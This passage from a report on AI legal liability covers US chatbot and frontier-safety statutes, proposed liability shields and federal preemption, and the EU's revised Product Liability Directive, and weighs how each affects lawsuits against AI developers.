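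Private suits can also make a pause harder. Some AI users have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google under antitrust law, arguing that the companies broke competition law by announcing that they would "pace the frontier", or slow down together, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. The same companies also face a suit for continuing development. Only legislation could reliably protect an agreement to slow down from antitrust claims.

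### Statutes that help plaintiffs

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires companion chatbots to have safeguards such as a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The fixed sum matters when harms are real but small. Under ordinary tort law, a teenager who suffered a week of distress would have a claim too small to interest a lawyer, but at $1,000 each, 10,000 similar violations would be worth $10 million.

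SB 53, which addresses the most serious risks, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state. The attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but private lawyers cannot. The law may still help private plaintiffs indirectly. If a developer publishes a promise to isolate its dangerous tests and then breaks it, a victim's lawyer can show the jury that promise.

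The AI LEAD Act would do the most for a specialised bar. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products nationwide, which would settle the dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Injured people, states and the federal government could sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings. Developers couldn't use their terms of service to make users waive these rights, and states could still adopt stronger protections. Congress hasn't passed the bill. If it doesn't do so before the new Congress meets in January 2027, the bill will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

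### Shields and preemption

Congress could also block many of these lawsuits by passing a law that overrides state law, known as federal preemption, because most injury claims arise under state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. By May 2026 the department and Elon Musk's xAI were both fighting Colorado's AI law, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026).

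An executive order can't abolish a family's negligence claim, so only Congress could preempt the chatbot suits wholesale. Congress looks less likely to do so after the November 2026 elections, because the Democrats who won control have stressed the need to regulate AI. A compromise law that overrides state regulation of AI might leave lawsuits alone or block some of them, depending on its wording. The cigarette labelling law, for example, blocked Rose Cipollone's claims about warnings but not about fraud.

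A liability shield limits lawsuits directly. Several proposals would give developers one in exchange for some form of openness or oversight:

- The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would protect developers when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses their AI, provided they publish how the model works and where it fails. Congress hasn't passed it.
- California's SB 813 would have made it harder to sue developers certified by approved private bodies. It stalled in 2025.
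- An Illinois bill of 2026, SB 3444, proposed to protect frontier developers from liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause $1 billion in property damage. A developer would qualify if it had published safety reports and hadn't caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly.

Supporters of a liability shield have some good evidence. Small-plane manufacturers resumed production after Congress limited suits over old aircraft, and accidents fell. Fear of lawsuits led suppliers to abandon the market for medical implants that patients needed. AI developers face juries in fifty states with no agreed standard of care, and economic theory predicts that this uncertainty will lead them to take some wasteful precautions and skip some useful ones. A shield for companies that pass a demanding audit could give developers a clear standard to meet, and the audit would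 cost a careful company less than years of litigation.

Childhood vaccines are probably the best precedent for shielding AI developers from lawsuits. In 1986, when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market, Congress moved most injury claims into a fund that compensates victims without proof of fault. But vaccine makers also have to prove to the Food and Drug Administration that their products are safe and effective before selling them. AI developers have no such regulator or fund, so a shield adopted now would remove one source of pressure on them without replacing it with anything comparable.

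A liability shield would also remove discovery. GM's switch defect came out because a family could sue, after a regulator had looked at the same problem and missed it. Losing discovery is especially serious when the shield depends on published reports, because a company can publish an accurate report that leaves out the most worrying test. Oddly, the Illinois proposal would protect developers from claims over the harms for which their limited assets already shield them most.

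The case for some liability shields is stronger than this suggests. A small developer that passed an independent audit and carried insurance could reasonably ask for a cap on damages, and victims might gain from a defendant that can pay. The attorneys general who sued in October object to waiting for Congress to design such a shield. Kansas Attorney General Kris Kobach complained that members of Congress had introduced more than 150 AI bills and that the vast majority hadn't had a committee vote (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*).

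### Europe's new liability rules

A US liability shield wouldn't protect a developer from claims in Europe. EU member states must write the revised Product Liability Directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market from that date. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, whether customers download it or use it online. Manufacturers are strictly liable for defects and can be liable for those that later updates introduce.

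The directive makes defects and causation easier to prove. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a plaintiff can ask the court to presume a defect, or its link to the injury, by showing that it is likely. The developer then has to rebut the presumption. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume that its product was defective if it refuses. Medically recognised psychological harm counts as an injury, so a plaintiff in Europe with Ruiz's injuries could claim for the delusion as well as the harm to his kidneys.

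The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not purely financial loss or harm to society. It also excludes free software that isn't supplied commercially. It does not help victims of a disaster recover losses that exceed the developer's assets. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a companion proposal that would have made negligence claims over AI easier.

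European plaintiffs may have more favourable law than Americans but find fewer lawyers willing to take their cases. Punitive damages are rare in Europe, many countries restrict contingency fees, and courts usually award less for pain and suffering. If a French court would award €100,000 for an injury worth $1 million in California, a lawyer who needs $5 million of expert work to prove a defect would want many more French clients than American ones. A separate EU directive lets approved consumer organisations sue on behalf of groups, and they may be the first to test the new presumptions. They could save much of the cost if American plaintiffs had already made the developer's documents public.
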